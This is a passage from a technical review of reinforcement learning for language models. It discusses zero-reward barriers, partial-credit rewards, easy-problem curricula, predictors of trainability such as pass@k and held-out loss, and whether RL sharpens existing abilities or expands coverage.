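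TailRL also has a threshold. When it started with a success rate of 0.024%, it learned with groups of 16, but its success rate stayed close to zero with groups of 4.

### When every attempt fails

With no successes, more training doesn't help unless the reward distinguishes between failures. Verma describes a run that stayed at zero reward for 156 updates because the task was far too hard for the base model. The same set-up began to learn once it started from an easier task. Verma advises stopping if the first few updates bring no rewards, and notes that the problem was already visible at the fifth update.

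In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested methods that might be expected to get past this barrier. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter language model a list of connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model had to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint, and it never succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected, but three methods designed to help when successes are scarce also failed. All four methods worked on a smaller graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

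Two of the methods use dense rewards, which score the steps of an attempt as well as its final answer. VinePPO has the model complete its answer several times from just before a step and several times from just after it. The step's score is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it. If every completion fails, the score is zero, and the dense reward adds no information to the final answer's score.

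The other dense method, Progress Rewards, has a separate model finish the learner's answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried helper models that could solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, which produced non-zero scores on about 50% and 60% of steps, respectively. But the learner never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect the helpers were too unlike the learner. A helper may be able to finish from a position where the learner would still fail.

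The last method encourages diversity by rewarding the model for getting at least one of several attempts right. When nearly every attempt fails, its formula pushes the model very strongly away from the failed answers and gives it almost no correct answers to move towards. This also led to repeated characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero.

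### When partial credit works

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, overcame the barrier with a different kind of dense reward. Their task came from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write a sorting program in a language the researchers had invented for the task, such as a program that accepts only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, and training it with a reward only for fully correct programs produced no improvement.

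Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. If one failed program passes three tests out of ten and another passes six, GRPO can learn from the difference. This reward stopped rising after about 100 updates, when less than 0.01% of attempts were fully correct. From that point the researchers rewarded only fully correct programs. The model solved fewer than 1% of problems for about 450 more updates, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

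The model may have succeeded many times during the long stretch when its reward curve looked flat. Each update used 768 attempts, so 450 updates used about 346,000. If 0.1% of those attempts succeeded, the model had about 350 successes to learn from.

VinePPO's dense reward supplied no information because it scored each step by the full successes that came later, and there were none. Sun and colleagues' test cases did supply information, because they scored the failed program itself. None of the methods on the graph task gave direct credit for a partly correct path, such as one whose first five nodes were right. The experiments don't prove that such credit would have solved the graph problem, since they also used different models and tasks.

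The runs with the stronger helper models showed that a difference between failures is still not enough. Earning more partial credit also has to bring the policy closer to full success. A program that rejects every robot would pass all the tests where rejection is the right answer, but improving it might require a different design. On a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

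Changing the reward partway through probably mattered as well. Ramasubramanian and colleagues kept partial credit throughout their maze task, and GRPO and RLOO failed from the lowest starting points. Sun and colleagues used partial credit as a warm-up, then removed it. A later section covers whether solving these once-unsolvable puzzles counts as a new ability.

### Starting with easier problems

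Prakash and Buvanesh eventually got their model to solve the hard graphs without changing the learning algorithm. They mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve. A model trained only on these medium graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones. Skill at the medium graphs made success on the hard ones common, so the learner didn't have to find one by chance from its original success rate of zero.

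Other easy problems didn't help. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often explored just two branches of a hard graph before answering. When the branches had only two nodes, the model learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the training reward stuck at about 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the mixture.

It may be hard to know beforehand which easy problems will teach the right skill. Prakash and Buvanesh dealt with this by mixing all four kinds of graph in equal proportions, and the model learned to solve all of them. But they tested this on only one type of problem, and the mixture included the medium graphs, which they already knew were useful.

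Sun and colleagues' results also show that the type of easy problem matters. They first trained their model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The target puzzles involve finding patterns, and the model almost completely mastered them after practising recognising colour patterns, but not after practising treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers.

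Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that easy examples can be essential. In their task, a one-layer transformer is given two separate chains of connected points and must find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. Examples that start near the end are easy because they need few steps. If enough of the training examples are easy, the model learns to follow the chain one point at a time and can then handle longer examples too. The number of updates this takes grows only polynomially with the chain's length. If the share of easy examples shrinks towards zero, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

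This agrees with Huang and colleagues' proof that short problems can make longer ones learnable. Both proofs concern very simple networks, but Ran-Milo and colleagues also report supporting experiments with language models on mathematics problems.

A developer with no suitable easy problems can make some by supplying the beginning of a solution. For the learner in the previous section that gets each step right 80% of the time, supplying the first 18 steps of a 20-step problem raises the success rate from about 1% to 64%. The developer can then remove the supplied steps gradually during training, starting with the last.

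In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) used partial solutions from a stronger model in this way to train models on 128 mathematics problems that the base models always failed. On average across nine benchmarks, these models did at least as well as models trained with ordinary GRPO on 2,000 problems. The method reduces the number of problems needed, but it requires a stronger model that can write useful partial solutions.

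### When the learner supplies its own reward

All of these methods had a reliable way to check success. Without one, a learner with a low success rate can get worse. In *Trust Your Instincts*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models with no external measure of success. They rewarded each attempt for resembling the model's most confident attempts, because confident attempts had tended to succeed in earlier tests.

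For models that had seen very few human demonstrations, training raised success rates by 20 to 24 percentage points on three sets of simulated tasks where the rates began between 55% and 64%. On a set of longer tasks, the success rate fell from 17.3% to 11.0%.

A 17.3% success rate would have been plenty to learn from with a true success signal, since about 78% of groups of eight attempts would have contained both successes and failures. But when five out of six attempts fail, the most confident one may well be a failure, and training then makes the other attempts more like it. Chen and colleagues say the robot's attempts strayed so far from a correct solution that similarity to the confident ones became meaningless.

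The low starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because the same method raised success at lifting a pot with two robot arms from 10.1% to 39.8%. That task takes only 100 to 130 steps, so errors have less time to build up, and the confident attempts may have been more reliable examples to learn from.

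## Does a higher reward now predict more improvement later?

A model that almost never succeeds usually gains little from reinforcement learning, so among the lowest-scoring models, a higher score tends to predict faster progress. Among higher-scoring models, this relationship weakens and often reverses. Models that start with higher scores tend to gain less, and some finish behind models that started lower.

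A model near the maximum score has little left to gain, so a smaller gain doesn't always mean that the model has become harder to train. To detect a loss of trainability, we need to compare models with the same room to improve.

### Less room or less ability to learn

The two-action model from earlier isolates the effect of room for improvement. In this table, learners with different starting success rates each get 20 units of training.

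| Starting success rate | Success rate after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

As the starting success rate increases, the gain first rises and then falls, but the learners finish in the order they started. In this model, learners with the same success rate always learn at the same speed, so a learner that starts with a lower rate cannot overtake one that starts with a higher rate.

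If one real model overtakes another, something besides the score must affect how fast they learn. At the moment of overtaking, both have the same score and the same room to improve, yet one is improving faster.

The difference may lie in how their successes are spread across the problems. Suppose model A always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem half the time. Both score 0.50. Model A has nothing to learn from under GRPO, because all its attempts at a given problem earn the same reward. Model B gets a mix of successes and failures on each problem and could eventually solve them all.

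### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested the trainability claim on hundreds of language models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. They fine-tuned copies of three existing models, a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen, on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then trained the copies with GRPO. The fine-tuning varied in the number and length of the solutions and in the number of epochs, or passes over the same data. Each copy's score was its average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks.

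Copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to score higher afterwards. The earlier score explained 43% of the variance in the later one, a correlation of about 0.66.

This doesn't establish the trainability claim, which is about how much a copy gains. Suppose copies finish half a point higher for each extra point they start with. Those that start higher still finish higher, but they gain half a point less for each extra starting point. The gain rises with the starting score only if copies finish more than one point higher for each extra starting point.

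Some rankings also clearly reversed after reinforcement learning. Training the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model for eight epochs instead of two raised its score before reinforcement learning but lowered its score afterward. On one benchmark, Llama copies trained on varied examples without repetition started about 5 points below copies trained on repeated examples and finished about 6 points above them.

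Short examples could mislead in the same way. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its score rises fast. But after reinforcement learning, copies of the model that had trained on short examples did significantly worse than copies that had trained on randomly chosen ones.

Some repetition helped, though. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. The harm came from repeating the data many more times than that.

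The first score can be a poor predictor of the final score. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its first score substantially, but its final score stayed flat as the researchers added more examples and fell as they added more epochs.

Kang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each kind of preparation and reported the best result. Their final scores therefore partly reflect luck, and a typical run from the same starting point may score lower.

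### When the lower start finishes higher

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed example of one model overtaking another. In *Solvent*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to plan how to make a given molecule. The model works backwards from the molecule, one reaction at a time, until it reaches ingredients that a chemist can buy. It can check a catalogue along the way and revise its plan.

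Before the final stage of reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 9,550 successful plans that an earlier version had written. Its average success rate on four benchmarks was 26.42% after one epoch and 32.94% after three. They then trained the one-epoch and three-epoch models with the same reinforcement learning and tracked both on separate validation problems. The three-epoch model started ahead but levelled off sooner. The one-epoch model overtook it and reached 53.40%, while the three-epoch model reached 47.43%.

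A lack of room to improve can't explain this, because the one-epoch model passed the three-epoch model's best score of 47.43% and went on to gain another 6 points. The comparison seems to rest on one run from each starting point, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is about three times the 2-point variation that Khatri and colleagues saw between repeated runs in their own experiments.

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes the same pattern in a model that learns to navigate software screens. Among copies fine-tuned for one to five epochs, the one-epoch copy started with a lower reward but learned faster and settled at the highest reward.

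Long fine-tuning doesn't always do this damage. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), the first 2,000 steps of fine-tuning greatly increased how much a model could later gain from reinforcement learning. Continuing to 4,000 steps, until the model had nearly memorised its examples, made little further difference.

The fine-tuning method also matters, even when the examples stay the same. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 19 models on logic puzzles using different formulas, then gave them all the same GRPO training. The ranking changed considerably. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the formula that trained only on tokens to which the model already gave a fairly high probability scored best before reinforcement learning and worst after it.

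Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the examples and the learner's own behaviour. Another model wrote the example solutions, and some of their steps help only if the learner continues as that model did. During reinforcement learning, the learner may copy such a step, then continue in its own way and fail to solve the problem.

Their remedy, PEAR, gives less weight to these steps. In its basic form, PEAR weights each token by the probability that the learner would write the rest of the example, divided by the probability that the original writer would. If those probabilities are 0.036 and 0.72, the token gets a weight of 0.05. The method also discounts long continuations and limits extreme weights.

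After reinforcement learning on a different collection of puzzles, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 38.3% when prepared with PEAR and 13.1% when prepared with ordinary fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 61.7% with PEAR and 53.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. PEAR didn't always improve the score before reinforcement learning, so a developer who chose between models by that score could have rejected the one that would score higher afterward.

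### Better predictors than the current score

Kang and colleagues found two measurements that predicted the final score better than pass@1. One is pass@64, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. The other is held-out loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to worked solutions that weren't in its training data. The table shows the rank correlation of each measurement with the final score, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order.

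| Model and what varied in fine-tuning | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, amount of data and repetition | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, amount of data and repetition | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama, choice of examples | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Mistral, choice of examples | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss isn't comparable across models trained on different kinds of examples, because any set of held-out solutions will resemble some models' training examples more than others'. The correlations are strong, but each comes from only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models, all tested on mathematics.

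An example shows why these measurements might work. Suppose a model knows two methods but hasn't learned which one each problem needs. Method A solves 80% of the problems and method B solves the other 20%. The model tries A on 50% of its attempts and B on 30%, and wastes the rest, so its success rate is 46%. More fine-tuning raises its use of A to 95% of attempts and cuts its use of B to 1%, and its success rate rises to 76%.

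The model now looks much better but has less to learn from. On problems that need method B, where it has the most left to gain, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts has fallen from 99.7% to 15%.

Pass@64 falls from nearly 1 to 0.89, because the model now fails some of these problems even with 64 attempts. Held-out loss, counting only the choice of method, rises from 0.80 to 0.96. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the method that works, so it grows quickly as that probability gets close to zero.

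*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also supports pass@k as a predictor. It finds that, for copies of a model saved early in pre-training, pass@k before reinforcement learning indicated whether the training would help.

However, pass@k isn't fully reliable at either small or large k. In Wang and colleagues' chemistry experiment, pass@8 rose from 69.62% after one epoch to 75.26% after three, so ranking by pass@8 wrongly put the three-epoch model ahead. Zhang and colleagues found that even pass@k at large k didn't always rank fine-tuning methods correctly.

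Held-out loss predicted later improvement better in the chemistry experiment, rising from 0.285 after one epoch to 0.306 after three. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, also did better. It fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and a model with low entropy tries fewer alternatives. But after two epochs the loss was almost the same as after one, while the success rate was already 32.61%. Two epochs might have been the best choice, but Wang and colleagues compared only the one-epoch and three-epoch models after reinforcement learning.

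### Equal scores, unequal gains

Comparing models that start with about the same score also rules out differences in room for improvement. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two such 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by writing (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

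Qwen and Llama started with scores that Gandhi and colleagues describe as similar and low. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30. They also showed more verification (checking results) and backtracking (abandoning approaches that weren't working). Gandhi and colleagues looked for two other habits, subgoal setting (breaking a problem into parts) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama.

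The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone couldn't show that the habits caused the larger gain. Gandhi and colleagues therefore taught Llama the habits by fine-tuning it on 1,000 Countdown solutions, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display particular habits. They call this step priming. When they repeated the reinforcement learning, the primed Llama matched Qwen.

Priming Llama with placeholder text as long as the example solutions left it at about 30% to 35%, so learning to write longer answers did not alone explain its improvement. Examples with the same habits but only wrong answers worked as well as those with correct answers, so the improvement did not depend on correct answers either.

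Priming might also have taught Llama something specific to Countdown. To check, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text in which the habits were common. They trained a control version on the same amount of text in which the habits were rare. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the first version did about as well as Qwen, and the control improved much less.

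These experiments are strong evidence that the habits caused the larger gain, at least in this game. The evidence is strongest for backtracking. All five sets of examples designed to teach habits included it, so the experiments don't show whether any of the other three habits would have been enough alone. When Llama had learned all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but made subgoal setting and backward chaining less common.

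### Starting points from which training fails

Some starting policies make no lasting progress under a reward that works well for others. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, trained models to answer questions that require several searches. The model had to write a plan of sub-questions before its first search, then follow it. Qian and colleagues report one starting point that led to steady improvement and three that failed:

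- A 3-billion-parameter base model that had already learned to summarise search results improved steadily.
- The same base model without that earlier training reached a score of 0.55 during training, then collapsed to 0.10.
- A version that developers had tuned to follow instructions began with an entropy of about 0.06 and stayed there. It wrote plans in the right format but didn't use them in its reasoning.
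- A 4-billion-parameter model from a newer family learned stably for about 50 updates. Its entropy then shot up, its output lost the required format and the reward disappeared.

Qian and colleagues conclude that a starting policy needs enough variety, stable training and the component skills of the task. The evidence is strongest for component skills, because that comparison used the same base model with and without one such skill. The evidence for each of the other two conditions comes from a single model that failed. There is no obvious entropy threshold, since the successful run kept improving as its entropy fell to about 0.1.

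Qian and colleagues found that every model they tested could learn the task after fine-tuning on 4,500 plans written by the successful 3-billion-parameter model. Plans from a 72-billion-parameter model worked less well, even though the researchers kept only those with correct answers. After fine-tuning on these, reinforcement learning collapsed in several runs for two of the three models they tried. Their explanation, which resembles Zhang and colleagues', is that the small models couldn't reliably reproduce the large model's way of working, so good examples gave them a poor starting point.

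### When a higher starting score does help

Higher reward now most clearly predicts more improvement later when some starting points almost never succeed, for the reasons in the previous section. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially produced the desired text on 0.3% of attempts reached only 7% after training, even with a reward for partial matches.

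The contrast was larger for Wang and colleagues' chemistry model. When they skipped two of its preparation stages, the final reinforcement learning started from a version that averaged 6.26% on the benchmarks instead of 29.19%. After 600 updates, the weaker version had reached 9.31% on the validation problems and the stronger one 45.69%. The weaker version was also handicapped because many of its answers broke off early or contained badly formed catalogue queries.

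But a capable model can also score near zero. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, separately using one set of correct solutions and 360 sets with deliberate errors. Before reinforcement learning, the model's pass@2 was 43.61% with the correct set and almost exactly zero with the worst of the others. Afterward, it was 60.71% with the correct set and no more than 2 points lower with any other set.

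The most harmful sets contained correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. A model that has learned to write such solutions may only need to correct its last line. Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between these 361 models' scores before and after reinforcement learning, but the final scores were so similar that there was little to predict.

They then tried examples that taught only the layout of an answer. Fine-tuning on just eight of these, all with wrong sums, before reinforcement learning led to a final score of 69.30%, compared with 35.00% for reinforcement learning without fine-tuning. Some of this gap is probably due to the strict marking, which accepted an answer only if it came after a particular symbol. With 32 attempts per problem, the gap shrank to less than 10 points.

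Differences in starting scores can also mostly disappear during training. *PRIOR* (2026) describes three versions of a model that answers questions about images and can use tools. They scored 59.3%, 47.4% and 43.5% before reinforcement learning, and 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2% after it. The versions ranked in the opposite order before training when tested without tools, so which one started ahead depended on whether the test allowed tools.

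Models that start higher may also stay ahead because the later training is short. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports results on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. After 30 steps of reinforcement learning, models with one, two and three epochs of fine-tuning scored 43.0%, 47.1% and 48.7%. A model without fine-tuning rose only from 21.7% to 24.9%. More fine-tuning gave a better result, but 30 steps may have been too few for a model that started lower to catch up. By comparison, the final stage of the chemistry model's training lasted 780 updates.

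In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with more pre-training gained more from the same reinforcement learning. This is more direct evidence for the trainability claim because it concerns the gain itself. But the extra pre-training could have taught the models both to play better and to learn faster, without the higher score contributing to the faster learning.

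## Does training for reward add ability, or use up the capacity to learn?

A model that earns more reward after reinforcement learning isn't necessarily a better one to train further. It may have gained abilities that further training can build on, or it may only have become more likely to give answers it could already produce, while losing others it used to find occasionally.

Training for reward can add ability and use up the capacity to learn in the same run. In experiments on mathematics, models have learned to solve some problems they had always failed and stopped solving others they had solved only rarely. There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning damages a language model's network so that it learns less from the same data.

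### The case for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

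They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

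On the new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 updates, and most of the loss in coverage came after that. The loss also depended somewhat on the algorithm. In a comparison of six, coverage of the new problems ended between 2.1 points below and 0.6 points above the base model's.

In two problem-by-problem comparisons, the trained model also solved fewer problems than its starting model. On a 30-problem mathematics exam, one base model solved 23 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, a trained model failed four that its starting model could solve and solved one that its starting model could not.

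With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems each model solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the base model's advantage on these problems. They also made the trained model's output more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. This raised the trained model's coverage a little, but the base model's was still higher.

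Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. The evidence for this is weaker, because they measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model using only 16 answers to each of two problems. The claim is also meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts, since, as they acknowledge, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution.

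### Why lost coverage slows later learning

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on problem A from 50% to 95% but lowers its rate on problem B from 5% to 0.05%. The average reward rises from 0.275 to 0.475, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.56.

The average reward could still rise by about 0.525, but only 0.025 of that can come from A. The rest has to come from B, where the success rate has fallen from 5% to 0.05%. About a third of groups of eight attempts at B used to contain a success, and now about one in 250 does. In the two-action model from earlier, reaching 50% on B would have taken about 25 units of training from 5%, but takes about 2,014 from 0.05%.

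Theoretical work also supports this. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Foster and colleagues that reinforcement learning often can't succeed unless the base model already covers the desired answers well. This helps explain why pass@64 was a better predictor of later gains than pass@1 in the previous section.

### Gains hidden by losses

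In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues disputed the sharpening conclusion. They argued that earlier runs had stopped too soon and relied too much on subjects such as mathematics, on which models had already been trained heavily. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on a mixture that included logic puzzles. Its coverage rose, especially on tasks where the base model had done badly.

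Longer training can't be the whole explanation. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, divided mathematics problems by difficulty and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on different subsets. The base model's pass@128 on a set of olympiad problems was 68.8%. After 512 updates, it was 69.9% with training on hard problems only, 67.9% with all problems and 66.4% with easy problems only. When they continued the hard-only run to 2,048 updates, overall coverage fell.

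During that decline, the model was still learning to solve new problems, since the hard-only run's coverage kept rising on problems that the base model had always failed. The base model may have failed some of those by chance, but chance would have helped the model trained on the full dataset too, and that model improved much less. The hard-only run's total coverage fell because the model was forgetting easier problems.

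This could explain why Yue and colleagues and the ProRL team got different results. A base model that already solves most of a benchmark has many solutions it could lose during training, so the losses can outweigh the gains. It solves few unfamiliar puzzles to begin with, so gains there are easier to see.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for the losses. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate it will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. It can also narrow the model's range of answers and so reduce coverage on other problems.

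In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model made 20 training passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. By the end, 64% of its training was on problems it solved at least seven times out of eight, up from 16% at the start. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

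Yuan and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, mostly early on, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolved. Both counts include some noise. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the problem could look newly solvable on a second test even if the model hadn't changed.

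In their more convincing experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, with a larger drop at higher success rates.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of failures, as noted earlier, but Yuan and colleagues used a different rule, which gives every failed attempt a reward of −1 and so makes it less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, some of them correct. On the star graphs, where the model never succeeded, making failures less likely produced gibberish. Here the model could sometimes solve many of the problems, since even a problem with a 5% success rate produces eight failures in a row 66% of the time.

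Yuan and colleagues turned this into a method that puts most of its weight on groups without a success. It mostly preserved coverage. On three benchmarks, pass@256 ended between 0 and 0.4 points above the base model's, whereas REINFORCE, a simpler standard algorithm, lost between 4.2 and 9.8 points. On a fourth benchmark, coverage rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of three problems. The results are good evidence that training doesn't have to reduce coverage, and weaker evidence that it increases coverage much.

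### What happens to the lost solutions

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes how a model can lose a rare solution that never earned a bad reward. When the model rarely solves a problem, most groups of sampled answers contain no success, so they give GRPO no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights and may remove the rare solution before training can reinforce it.

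Zhou reports experiments supporting this, but some of the numbers are hard to trust. The scores for the base model and one trained model match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal, although the two papers used different training schedules for the trained model. Zhou also reports an average of 201 lost problems overall but 654 in one subset, which can't both describe the same set of problems. The mechanism is plausible without these experiments because it follows from how GRPO scores a group.

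Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked directly for the missing solutions. They used Countdown, the number game from the previous section, because a program can list every valid solution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a critic, and sampled 320 attempts at each of 150 problems.

| Updates | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all valid solutions found |
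|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

In this run, coverage as measured by pass@256 was higher after 275 updates than before training, but much lower than after 50 updates, so whether training expanded or reduced it depends on the starting point. Some of the early rise was probably due to better formatting, since fewer than 3% of the base model's answers had a valid format.

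The trained model could still finish many of the solutions it had stopped finding. When Zhou and Li supplied just the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", for solutions it rarely began, it completed a solution of the required kind 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint. Earlier in training, after 50 updates, the model succeeded only 11.3% of the time with the same sort of hint. Training had made the model better at finishing solutions but reduced the variety of ways it started them.

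Some of this loss was reversible. When Zhou and Li blended some of the final model's layers with those saved at update 50, the share of solutions the model found rose by 37%, with no loss in pass@1. Lower coverage therefore doesn't always mean the ability has gone. It is still a problem for on-policy training, which can't reinforce a solution the model never starts.

### When coverage rises

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report one of the clearest increases in coverage. They trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 attempts at every problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered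 it by 0.5 points.

This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the model also had the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can gain coverage by imitating a stronger one. But the teacher supplied only 20 solutions per round, so the result suggests that a little outside help can give reinforcement learning something new to reinforce.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during reinforcement learning, without a teacher. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trained the very large model on coding tasks and never used the same task twice. The result fits Yuan and colleagues' explanation, since the model had no chance to keep practising tasks it had already solved. But the model, tasks and algorithm all differ from those in the mathematics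 experiments, so any of these differences could be responsible for the rise.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also measured rising coverage but concluded that training had only sharpened the model. They tested saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. From the first copy to the last, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They regard the high coverage as proof that the model already had the ability to solve the problems.

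That conclusion doesn't follow, because the first copy had already been through 200 updates of reinforcement learning and so can't show what the model could do beforehand. In Zhou and Li's run, coverage changed most in the first 50 updates. The rise in pass@256 doesn't show that the model gained ability either, because it amounts to only about three of the 128 problems tested.

Even a large rise in pass@256 wouldn't settle whether training added ability. If training raises the probability of a rare solution from 0.1% to 1%, pass@256 on that problem goes from 23% to 92%, even though the model could already produce the solution.

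For their second argument, Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the network's internal activity. The main classifier worked about equally well on every copy of the model, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is decent evidence that the network's representation of those errors didn't change. But pass@1 rose by only about three points, so there may have been little change to find. A model can also learn to choose better methods without getting better at noticing planted errors.

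For long problems, sharpening and expansion can be the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making each step more reliable lets a model reach solutions it couldn't reach before. On a 100-step problem, increasing a model's success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises its pass@256 from practically zero to 78%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it would almost never have solved before. For later learning, whether we call this sharpening or expansion matters less than whether successes have become common enough to appear in training.

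### Damage to the network itself

A learner might also stop improving because its network has lost plasticity. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes two forms of this loss. The network may fail to fit new data, or it may fit the new data but do badly on unseen examples. Such a network may learn little even from good data. Lost coverage is a different problem, since even a network that can still learn well gains nothing from GRPO if all its attempts fail.

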